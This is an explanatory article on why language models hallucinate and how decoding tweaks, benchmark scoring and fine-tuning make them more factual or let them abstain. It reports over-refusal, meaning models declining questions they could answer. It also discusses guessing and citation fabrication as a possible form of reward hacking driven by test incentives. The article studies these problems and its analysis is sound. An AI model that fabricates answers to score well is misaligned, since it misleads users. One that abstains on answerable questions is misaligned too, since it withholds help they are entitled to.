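# Training and decoding methods that make language models more factual or let them say "I don't know"

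## Why a language model guesses, and how guessing is scored

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text one token (usually a word or part of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. These models answer many factual questions correctly, but they also hallucinate, meaning they state plausible falsehoods as fact. The false answers read just like the true ones, so a user who doesn't already know the answer can't easily tell which are false.

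One way to reduce hallucination is to give the model outside help, such as a search engine. Engineers can also change the model itself by altering decoding, fine-tuning it to make fewer false claims, or training it to say "I don't know". Any of these methods can remove correct answers along with errors. A model that declines every question never hallucinates, but it is useless. So the useful measure of a remedy is how many correct answers it loses relative to the errors it prevents.

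Abstention is declining to answer for lack of knowledge. It differs from a safety refusal, where a model withholds an answer because it could do harm. A model that won't explain how to pick a lock, for example, may be able to do so. People often use "refusal" for both, which confuses a lot of discussion. Over-refusal here means the error of abstaining on a question that the model could have answered correctly.

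### How a model comes to hold a fact weakly

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (billions of internal numbers) until its next-token probabilities fit what comes next in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples.

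Neither stage stores facts as entries that a program could look up. A fact repeated in thousands of documents leaves a much stronger trace in the parameters than a fact from a single obituary, which may leave none. The model must still compute probabilities for the next token in either case. If the question is when an obscure person was born, the model has learned that the answer should be a date much better than it has learned which date is correct, but decoding still picks one.

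In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares the task to sorting pet photos by the pet's birthday, which no classifier can do because the photos contain no pattern to learn.

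The paper turns this intuition into a lower bound on errors. It considers the simpler task of deciding whether a statement is valid, where half the test statements are true and half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do this task if we label a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a cut-off (one divided by the number of possible falsehoods). If the model does the task badly, either many falsehoods are above the cut-off, and the model will sometimes write them, or many truths are below it. In the second case, a model whose probabilities match its training text overall must still place as much probability below the cut-off as the training text does, and nearly every statement there is false. The rate at which the model generates errors is therefore at least about twice its error rate on the simpler task. Two corrections reduce the bound, one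 for the ratio of valid answers to false ones and one for miscalibration (the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text). For birthdays the first correction is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one.

An earlier result, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), is a special case. It links the hallucination rate on arbitrary facts to the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to an estimator of Alan Turing's, in which the share of a sample that appeared only once is a good guide to how much the sample missed.

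Hallucination, in the ordinary sense of the word, is avoidable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Some researchers still think hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input, but the proof counts any mismatch with the truth as a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know". The bound from Kalai and colleagues applies to base models, which pretraining pushes to imitate the distribution of text, so it doesn't explain why finished assistants still guess.

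### When a guess pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, takes away c points for an error and gives 0 for abstaining. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p)c points from answering. That beats zero exactly when

p > c/(1 + c).

If there is no penalty for errors, c is 0 and so is the threshold. Guessing a random birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, then scores better on average than "I don't know". If an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

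Most tests set c to zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that appear on influential leaderboards. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test academic knowledge, and SWE-bench, which tests software repair. The exception is WildBench, where a second language model grades chat responses on a ten-point scale, but even its scoring may favor guessing. Under its rubric, a fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6, while a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and an honest "I don't know" might be graded as unhelpful. Kalai and colleagues argue that because developers want high scores on these tests, they end up with models that guess when unsure, even outside tests.

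OpenAI gives an example of what scoring by correct answers alone hides, using SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers puts o4-mini ahead, even though it makes 49 more errors per hundred questions and gets only 2 more right. By these figures, o4-mini is the better choice only if an error does less than about 4% as much harm as a correct answer does good. This is a rough estimate because it compares two different models, but it is hard to think of a use where errors matter so little.

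Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because the penalty for an error is t/(1 − t) points. This is the formula above, rearranged. (For t = 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They want the threshold stated because developers must otherwise guess how cautious their model should be, and no single level of caution suits every test. If the threshold is stated, one model can do best on every test by adjusting its caution to the instructions.

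They also want the penalties included in mainstream tests, such as SWE-bench. They argue that adding one more hallucination test does little to offset all the others that reward guessing. They seem fairly clearly right about factual questions, but coding is more doubtful. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, agrees that accuracy-only grading encourages guessing. But in its launch article for a rival kind of benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), it points out that attempts that might fail can be useful when writing new software.

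### Are incentives really the cause?

The derivation shows what a test-taker should do to maximise its score. Whether scoring made today's models guess is an empirical question, and some people think it did not.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, attribute hallucination to the transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models. They argue that a transformer must always output a next token, and that its probabilities reflect how densely the training text covers a topic rather than whether a statement is true. In their view, it therefore has no internal basis for deciding when to abstain, "I don't know" is just another learned phrase, and only an outside check can stop hallucination. As evidence, they present their own system, the Licensing Oracle, which compares each claim with a structured store of facts and forces an abstention when a claim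 fails this check.

Kalai and colleagues agree with part of this argument. They also hold that base models will err, and their proof doesn't depend on the transformer. The rest looks too strong. An abstention is a learned phrase, but what matters is whether the model uses it on questions it can't answer, and thin coverage in the training text is a decent sign that a model lacks a fact. The SimpleQA figures also suggest that models can abstain selectively. If o4-mini had abstained on a random half of the questions, its accuracy would have dropped to about 12%. The newer model abstained on half and still got 22% right. It may simply know more, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is unlikely to have abstained at random. The Licensing Oracle is evidence that an outside check is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

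A direct test produced a result that is harder to reconcile with the incentive account. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) fixed the hypotheses in advance and put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open-weight models, from base models to fully post-trained ones. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the original base models. Naboulsi also requested equally long answers as a control and found that length alone wasn't responsible.

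The evidence so far fits this explanation. The crucial comparison was between questions whose source is too obscure for the model to have memorised and questions with no source. The model can't produce a genuine citation in either case, so a difference between them would point to incentives rather than ignorance. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest. It didn't, and testing three more models didn't change the result. The study concludes that reward is "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause, because plain instruction-following could produce the same pattern. A model that has learned to do as users ask will supply citations when asked for them. Human raters' preferences are another possible cause, since post-training often rewards what raters like, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that they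 prefer responses that agree with them. Separating these causes requires changing the reward during training, as the reinforcement-learning work of 2025 and 2026 does.

### Two hallucination rates, and where models stand

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. Its original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from tax to Python libraries, and the models had no search tools. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but doesn't give the size of the penalty. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so the penalty c is 1 and the break-even confidence is one half.

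At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a later version might halve the penalty.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", a name used for two different quantities. One is the error share, which is wrong answers as a percentage of all questions. The other, which Artificial Analysis uses and which is called the AA hallucination rate here, is wrong answers as a percentage of the questions the model did not answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and an AA hallucination rate of 72.6% on the original question set. Its error share was therefore about 24% (72.6% of the remaining 32.8%). A reader who mistook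 the published rate for an error share would think the model was wrong on almost three questions in four instead of about one in four.

A low AA rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, either. In an older snapshot from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Version 1.1 of the benchmark has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, the early November 2026 scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are far higher than those at launch. Gemini 4 Carbon (High) leads with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The table shows how many of every 100 questions two of these models got right, how many they got wrong, and the rest. The accuracy and net score for Fable 5.1 are published figures, as are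 the net score and AA rate for Gemini 4 Carbon. The other figures are calculated from these and rounded.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong (error share) | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or partly right | 10 | 37 |
| AA hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score (an error costs 1) | 46 | 54 |

Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 9 fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 and makes about 17 fewer errors. Which is better depends on c, the penalty for an error. The two models tie when c is a little over half the credit for a correct answer. Fable 5.1 scores higher below that point and Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher above it. At c = 3, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 against Gemini 4 Carbon's 45. A model can also be more cautious than is best for its net score. Gemini 4 Argon (High) has the lowest AA rate on the page, 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net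 score, which implies that it answers fewer than half the questions correctly.

Penalties for guessing have now reached a general leaderboard as well. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall ranking gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low AA hallucination rate. This is roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but with this choice of rate, a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. Suppose Fable 5.1 correctly answered another 5% of the questions, all ones it had abstained on, and changed nothing else. Its error share would stay at 22%, but its AA rate would climb from 69% to 81%, because the same errors would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. By calculation, its combined contribution to the ranking would fall slightly, from 8.4 points to 8.2, a problem the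 net score doesn't have.

A model can make fewer errors without giving fewer correct answers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its AA hallucination rate at 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no loss of accuracy.

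## 2022–2023: changing how the next word is chosen

Changing the decoding procedure can change a model's answers without changing its parameters. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. It produces a wrong answer when the model has learned the right one but gives a slightly higher probability to a more common wrong one. From 2022, researchers tried to recover the right answers by comparing next-token probabilities from a better-informed source and a worse-informed one, and favoring tokens whose probability was much higher in the first.

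### Subtracting a smaller model

The idea comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a paper about dull and rambling text rather than false claims. Greedy decoding tends to produce repetition, and random sampling tends to drift off topic. Small models do worse than large ones on both counts. Li and colleagues therefore ran a large "expert" model and a small "amateur" model on the same text and scored each possible next token by

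log p(expert) − log p(amateur).

Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing probabilities, so a token scores well if its probability under the expert is many times its probability under the amateur. In one example, the correct next token was the year "1961". The expert gave it a probability of only 0.1, but it scored higher than the more likely "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which would have repeated earlier text.

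Choosing tokens by this score alone can produce nonsense. In the same example, the expert gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the amateur gave it one nearly 40,000 times smaller, so "NetMessage" scored higher than "1961". The score can also be too low for easy tokens. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its score is almost zero and bad continuations can score higher. Li and colleagues fixed both problems with a plausibility cut-off, which drops any token with less than a tenth of the probability of the expert's top token. When the expert gives one token nearly all the probability, only that token remains and the score has no effect.

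Human raters judged the results more coherent than ordinary sampled text. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the text was true.

### Subtracting an earlier layer

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, applied the same idea to factual errors and removed the need for a second model. A transformer is a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smallest model they tested. Each layer revises the numbers that represent the text so far, and an output step turns the last layer's numbers into next-token probabilities. The same output step also works, roughly, on earlier layers, so a half-finished computation can play the amateur. For each new token, DoLa (short for "decoding by contrasting layers") does the following:

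1. It computes next-token probabilities from the final layer and from a set of earlier layers.
2. It picks the early layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions and then takes the mean distance of each from that average. It is zero if they are identical and largest if they have no tokens in common.
3. It drops every token whose final-layer probability is below 0.1 of the top token's.
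4. It scores the remaining tokens by log(q_final/q_early) and converts the scores back into probabilities.
5. It penalizes tokens that have already appeared, because the contrast sometimes made long answers repetitive.

The rationale is that later layers add factual knowledge. Chuang and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, who was the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The probabilities for words like "was" and "the" settled by the middle layers, but those for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers.

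Suppose the question is the capital of Washington State, with these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Final layer | Early layer | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 2.1 |
| gasket | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 4.6 |

Greedy decoding picks Seattle. The contrast ranks Olympia first because its probability grew eightfold between the layers, while Seattle's stayed the same. Without a cut-off, "gasket" would score higher than both, but the cut-off of 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.05 removes it. Olympia ends up with a probability of 89%.

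The cut-off doesn't protect against plausible wrong answers. If Tacoma, another city in the state, had a probability of 0.06 in the final layer and 0.001 in the early one, it would pass the cut-off and beat Olympia with a ratio of 60. DoLa favors any answer whose probability rises in the later layers, so it only helps if those answers are usually true.

### What happened to the abstentions

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as how long to wait before reporting a missing person, that invite popular misconceptions. A fine-tuned GPT-3 judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. On LLaMA models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points.

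The multiple-choice results are much weaker. MC1, the strictest score, is the share of questions on which the model gives the single correct option the highest probability. It rose from 25.6% to 32.2% at 7B, but rose only slightly at 13B (28.3% to 28.9%) and 65B (30.8% to 31.1%), and fell at 33B (31.7% to 30.5%). Changes of about a point are probably noise on a test of this size. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) re-ran DoLa on the same models and found that MC1 rose at all four sizes, including from 30.4% to 32.0% at 33B.

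A looser score, MC2, measures the total probability given to all the true options. It rose from 40.6% to 63.8% for the 7B model, but half of that gain came from leaving out the last step of the calculation, which turns scores back into probabilities. With that step, MC2 was 52.2%. Chuang and colleagues report this and say they left the step out because the results were better.

The open-ended gains look different once abstentions are separated out. The paper lists how often each method produced "I have no comment". Since that reply counts as truthful, subtracting it from the truthful share gives the share of questions with a true answer, and everything not truthful is an error. At 33B, where contrastive decoding used LLaMA-7B as its amateur, the results per 100 questions were:

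| LLaMA-33B | Ordinary decoding | Contrastive decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, including abstentions | 62.5 | 81.5 | 56.4 |
| "I have no comment" | 38.1 | 62.7 | 8.2 |
| True answers | 24.4 | 18.8 | 48.2 |
| Errors | 37.5 | 18.5 | 43.6 |

Contrastive decoding made the model more truthful largely by getting it to decline to answer more often. This prevented 19 errors and lost about 6 true answers. DoLa led the model to answer more often, which added 24 true answers and 6 errors. It also made the model more accurate on the questions it attempted, with 53% of answers true compared with 39% for ordinary decoding. But some of the new answers were clearly worse than declining to answer. For example, the model originally declined to comment on the effects of red shoes, but with DoLa it answered that they make it harder to hide.

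By these figures, DoLa beats ordinary decoding at 33B unless an error does almost four times as much harm as a true answer does good. Contrastive decoding overtakes DoLa when the two are roughly equal. The published comparison is less kind to contrastive decoding because it treats abstaining as a failure. At 65B, contrastive decoding halved the errors, from 49.8% to 25.0%, and lost less than one true answer per hundred, which is a very good trade for anyone who minds errors. (The paper's combined truthful-and-informative scores for contrastive decoding seem to be calculated differently from the others. At 33B, the score is exactly the product of the two separate averages, which isn't so for DoLa or ordinary decoding.)

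Chuang and colleagues suspect that contrastive decoding amplified the reply "I have no comment" because the prompt included instructions for when to use it, and subtracting the 7B amateur favors replies that depend on the larger model's better instruction following. The effect might disappear without those instructions, so it does not establish that contrastive decoding finds the boundary of a model's knowledge. Contrastive decoding also lowered the 65B model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, from 51.2% to 44.0%, while DoLa raised it to 54.0%.

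At the other three sizes, DoLa gave more true answers and also reduced errors, by about 12 points at 7B, 10 at 13B and 4 at 65B. The early evidence for DoLa was fairly good, at least on models from early 2023.

### Do early layers know less or more?

Later methods still compared layers but used the comparison in different ways. *SLED* ("self logits evolution decoding", 2024) uses the earlier layers as a source of knowledge as well as a contrast. In a Google Research article, *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) explain that it takes a weighted average of every layer's probabilities. In their example, 6 toys cost 10 tokens each, with a 10% discount. After "6 x 10", the final layer gives "=" a higher probability, which skips the discount, while many intermediate layers give another "x" a higher probability, which leads to the right answer. They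 report accuracy gains of up to 16% over ordinary decoding and DoLa, with decoding about 4% slower than DoLa's.

*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to each token's score across the layers and uses the trend to adjust the final probabilities. The paper reports improvements of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA.

In *TRACE*, Ranade (2026) argues that no fixed rule can work, because the correct answer sometimes emerges only in later layers and sometimes is suppressed by them. In one example, the correct completion is strongest in the earliest layers, then weakens until a false one overtakes it. TRACE therefore chooses a type of correction for each question. It improved MC1 by an average of 12 points across 15 models and three benchmarks, with no losses. That is the best record of any method here, but TRACE picks from a list of candidate answers, so these results don't show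 that it would make free-form writing more accurate.

Ranade's diagnosis fits the toy problem and the Nobel Prize question, which point in opposite directions.

### Tests on newer models

Few independent tests use models from 2025 or 2026. Most comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method, who have less reason to get the best results from DoLa, and most use models from 2024 or earlier. Even Sakai and colleagues, writing in July 2026, relied mainly on the original LLaMA family. The SLED results include two 2025 models, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, but they come from an article by two of the method's developers.

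The existing comparisons are mostly discouraging. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tuned DoLa for each benchmark on Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. On TruthfulQA, informative answers rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, but truthful ones fell from 88.9% to 79.1%, so the share of untruthful answers rose from about 11% to 21%. The same pattern appeared at LLaMA-33B but was milder. On TriviaQA, a trivia test with less room for evasive answers, accuracy hardly changed (67.0% to 67.3%).

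Yu and colleagues also found a likely reason. DoLa often picked a very early layer, whose probabilities were almost uniform across the vocabulary. On average, fewer than one of that layer's top 25 tokens was also in the final layer's top 25. Dividing the final layer's probabilities by nearly constant values barely changes the order of the tokens, so the contrast has almost no effect. Their method skips a few middle layers instead of stopping early, which gives a weaker model whose probabilities are still informative.

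*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared several decoding methods on three models. Besides TruthfulQA, it used FreshQA, which includes questions about current facts, and FActScore. FActScore splits generated biographies into single claims and measures factual precision, the share of claims that are correct. The table gives each score under greedy decoding, then under DoLa.

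| | TruthfulQA (truthful and informative) | FreshQA (strict) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4 → 39.3 | 30.0 → 16.8 | 47.1 → 47.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6 → 43.0 | 26.3 → 26.0 | 47.0 → 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7 → 34.3 | 24.3 → 21.8 | 40.7 → 28.6 |

DoLa lowered seven of the nine scores, and SLED lowered six. Ryu and colleagues' own method, DESCAPE, penalizes tokens that depend unusually heavily on certain middle layers. It raised FActScore from 47.1 to 67.2 on Llama-3.1-8B, but by less than a point on the other two models.

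These numbers should be treated with some caution. The two groups tested the same Llama model on the same TruthfulQA questions with greedy decoding, yet one found 88.9% of the model's answers truthful and the other found 62.9%. Prompts and judges evidently affect the scores more than the choice of decoding method does. However, both groups found that DoLa made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful.

There is even less evidence on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) reports that neither DoLa nor any other decoding method tested raised the overall share of problems that QwQ-32B solved at least once in 16 attempts. The paper suggests this is because the model's uncertainty fluctuates from layer to layer, whereas DoLa relies on knowledge building up steadily.

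### What decoding can't fix

All the layer methods need access to a model's internal computations, so anyone can use them on open-weight models, but customers of closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 can use them only if the developer builds them in.

These methods also need tuning. DoLa worked best on TruthfulQA when it chose from the upper layers, and on long passages and reasoning when it chose from the lower ones. Chuang and colleagues used validation questions to decide between upper and lower layers for most tasks, but a chatbot gets a mix of question types. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) had to update SLED's code for newer models, with help from SLED's developers, and search for new settings for each model.

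Decoding can only bring out what the model has already learned. When Chuang and colleagues tried DoLa on GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, its accuracy at picking the true continuation of a news passage fell from 41.0% to 22.2%. They suspect that small models have learned too few facts for the layers to differ usefully. Even a large model can't recall a fact that was never in its training text, so for an obscure person's birthday, contrasting the layers only reorders the guesses. Researchers have also combined DoLa with fine-tuning, which can train a model to decline such questions. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that DESCAPE doesn't distinguish a fact the model never learned from one it learned but fails to produce. They have not used its signal to trigger abstention, which they leave for future work.

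## 2023–2026: fine-tuning for true claims and for admitting ignorance

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it can teach a model to leave out claims that it has no basis for. In November 2023, one paper trained models to write text with fewer false claims, and another trained them to admit when they were unsure of an answer. Most later work follows one of these two approaches.

### Preferring the truer response

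Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters to write more accurate biographies and medical answers. Checking facts by hand is slow and expensive, so they automated the process:

1. A model writes several responses to each prompt, such as ten short biographies of one person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each response into single claims.
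3. A scorer rates each claim, and the average is the response's score.
4. Every two responses to the same prompt form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one labelled as better. Ten biographies make 45 pairs.
5. The model trains on the pairs.

One scorer, FactTune-FS, uses FActScore, in which a small fine-tuned model checks each claim against Wikipedia. The other, FactTune-MC (for "model confidence"), needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a Llama model answers it 20 times. The score is the share of answers in the largest matching group, so it is 0.8 if 16 of the 20 answers are "cello". This measures how consistent the model's answers are, not whether the claim is right, so a biography that calls Ma a flutist would also get 0.8 for that claim.

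The training step comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Older methods first fitted a separate reward model to the preference pairs and then used reinforcement learning to raise its score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither. It adjusts the model to minimize this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(better)/π_ref(better)] − β log[π(worse)/π_ref(worse)])

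Here π is the probability the model gives a whole response, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before DPO began. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the better response and halves that of the worse one, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

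The constant β controls how far the model moves from its copy. In the example, the odds between the two responses shifted fourfold. With β at 0.1, the odds would have to shift about a millionfold to reduce the loss by the same amount.

The only factual signal in the loss is which response is labeled "better", and that label depends on the average score of each response's claims. A response with three claims, all true, therefore ranks above one with 15 true claims and two false ones, which can train a model to make fewer claims.

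Tian and colleagues tested the models on 59 well-known people who weren't in the training data. The table gives the average number of facts per biography for Llama-2-7B. SFT is supervised fine-tuning on example biographies, and DoLa is the decoding method that contrasts a model's layers.

| Llama-2-7B | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% |
| SFT with DoLa | 13.41 | 5.84 | 69.6% |
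| FactTune-MC | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6% |
| FactTune-FS | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% |
| Meta's chat version | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8% |

FactTune-FS gave about five more correct facts than SFT and made three fewer errors. FactTune-MC removed as many errors but lost almost one correct fact. It became more precise by leaving things out, which was still worthwhile. The chat version gave more correct facts than either but made three times as many errors.

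The results differed slightly when the chat version was the starting point. Both kinds of FactTune added correct facts and removed errors, but DoLa did nearly as well, with 21.00 correct and 5.19 incorrect facts, compared with 20.91 and 4.84 for FactTune-MC.

FActScore both labelled the training pairs for FactTune-FS and graded the results, so the measured gains might not have been real. To check, Tian and colleagues paid people to fact-check responses from the older Llama-1-7B. The raters found that the share of correct facts in biographies rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, while the FActScore figures rose from 66.9% to 92.1%. FActScore's figures were about eight points too high, but both methods showed a similar improvement. Human ratings of the medical answers also rose, from 66.2% to 83.8%.

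Adding DoLa to FactTune-FS gave mixed results. On Llama-1 biographies, it cut errors from 3.75 to 2.00 but also lost 2.4 correct facts. On Llama-2 biographies, it reduced the number of correct facts and increased the number of errors. It improved Llama-1's medical answers and barely changed Llama-2's.

Labelling whole responses also makes DPO reward false sentences in the better response and punish true ones in the worse response. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves both kinds of sentence out of the loss. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct sentences on the paper's main test from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for DPO without the mask. On biographies, which weren't in the training data, it cut errors from 31.6 to 15.2, but it also cut correct facts from 16.8 to 12.2.

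### Teaching a model to say "I am unsure"

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) trains models to say whether they are sure of an answer. The model first answers every training question once. The researchers then fine-tune it on the same questions, each with its correct answer followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. A variant replaces the answers to the missed questions with phrases like "I don't know" to teach the model to abstain.

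An unsupervised variant sorts the questions without checking the model's answers against the correct ones. The model answers each question ten times, and the researchers calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the ten that gave a particular answer. Ten identical answers give 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.3. The researchers label the half of the questions with the highest entropy "I am unsure". A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times therefore learns to say it is sure, and half the questions count as uncertain however much the model knows. Despite these flaws, the variant scored higher than the standard version in eight of twelve comparisons.

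The main score was average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in ten of twelve comparisons, but the gains were uneven. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, the gains were below half a point when the test covered the same subjects as the training data. On new subjects, R-Tuning raised LLaMA-13B's score from 64.12 to 77.30 but lowered LLaMA-7B's from 78.08 to 74.61. The 13B result may partly reflect a weak baseline, since the larger model scored well below the smaller one after ordinary fine-tuning.

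Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy on the questions that a model was willing to answer. This number flatters a model that often declines, because a model could answer only its one safest question and score 100%. With the "I don't know" variant, LLaMA-7B was right on 85.95% of the ParaRel questions it answered, compared with 63.72% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, it answered only 44.11% of them. The results per 100 questions, calculated from these figures, are:

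| LLaMA-7B on ParaRel | Ordinary fine-tuning | "I don't know" variant |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64 | 38 |
| Wrong (error share) | 36 | 6 |
| Abstained | 0 | 56 |

The model made 30 fewer errors but also gave 26 fewer correct answers. That is worthwhile only if an error does at least 86% as much harm as a correct answer does good.

After R-Tuning, LLaMA-7B declined 99% of unanswerable questions about made-up things, such as how long an invented animal lives in the wild, compared with 21% after ordinary fine-tuning. The test has no answerable questions, so it can't show whether the model also declines questions it could answer.

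### Why models decline questions they could answer

Over-refusal can be severe. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite an experiment in which training a model to say "I don't know" to questions it had answered incorrectly lowered its TriviaQA accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%. They attribute the over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data.

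One reason models trained to say "I don't know" may decline questions they can answer is that similar questions get opposite labels. A model might correctly give one minor poet's birthplace but not another's. It represents the two questions almost identically, yet it is trained to answer one and decline the other, so it may learn to decline both. Zhu and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of questions and found many such pairs. They argue that certainty is a better guide than correctness alone, because certainty changes gradually between similar questions, while correctness can flip.

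The other conflict arises because the labels record what the model knew before training, and training changes that. To measure this, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions that it already answered correctly, so the training added no new facts. Among the multiple-choice MMLU questions where the model had given the right option a probability below one half, that probability rose for 69%. Ordinary labels would still have taught the model to say "I don't know" to all of these questions. The effect seems much smaller when the model has to produce the answer itself. By their counts, the model improved on only about 12% of the TriviaQA questions it had been weak on.

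Their method, CRaFT, starts with a trial run of this kind and drops the weak questions on which the model improves. From the rest, it keeps the correctly answered questions on which the model is most certain, and makes "I don't know" the target answer for the weak questions on which the model is least certain. The table shows percentages of all questions for Llama-3-8B.

| Llama-3-8B | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong |
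|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 |
| Prompt allows "I don't know" | 50.0 | 17.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 |
| Fine-tuned, labels from correctness | 63.9 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 43.5 | 10.9 |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a fix for over-refusal, but it gave fewer correct answers than training on the simpler labels in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four tests. It mostly made the models more cautious. If an error subtracts as many points as a correct answer adds, CRaFT clearly beats the unchanged model on MMLU (44 points to 34). On TriviaQA, all four rows score between 32 and 34, so neither kind of fine-tuning helped by that measure.

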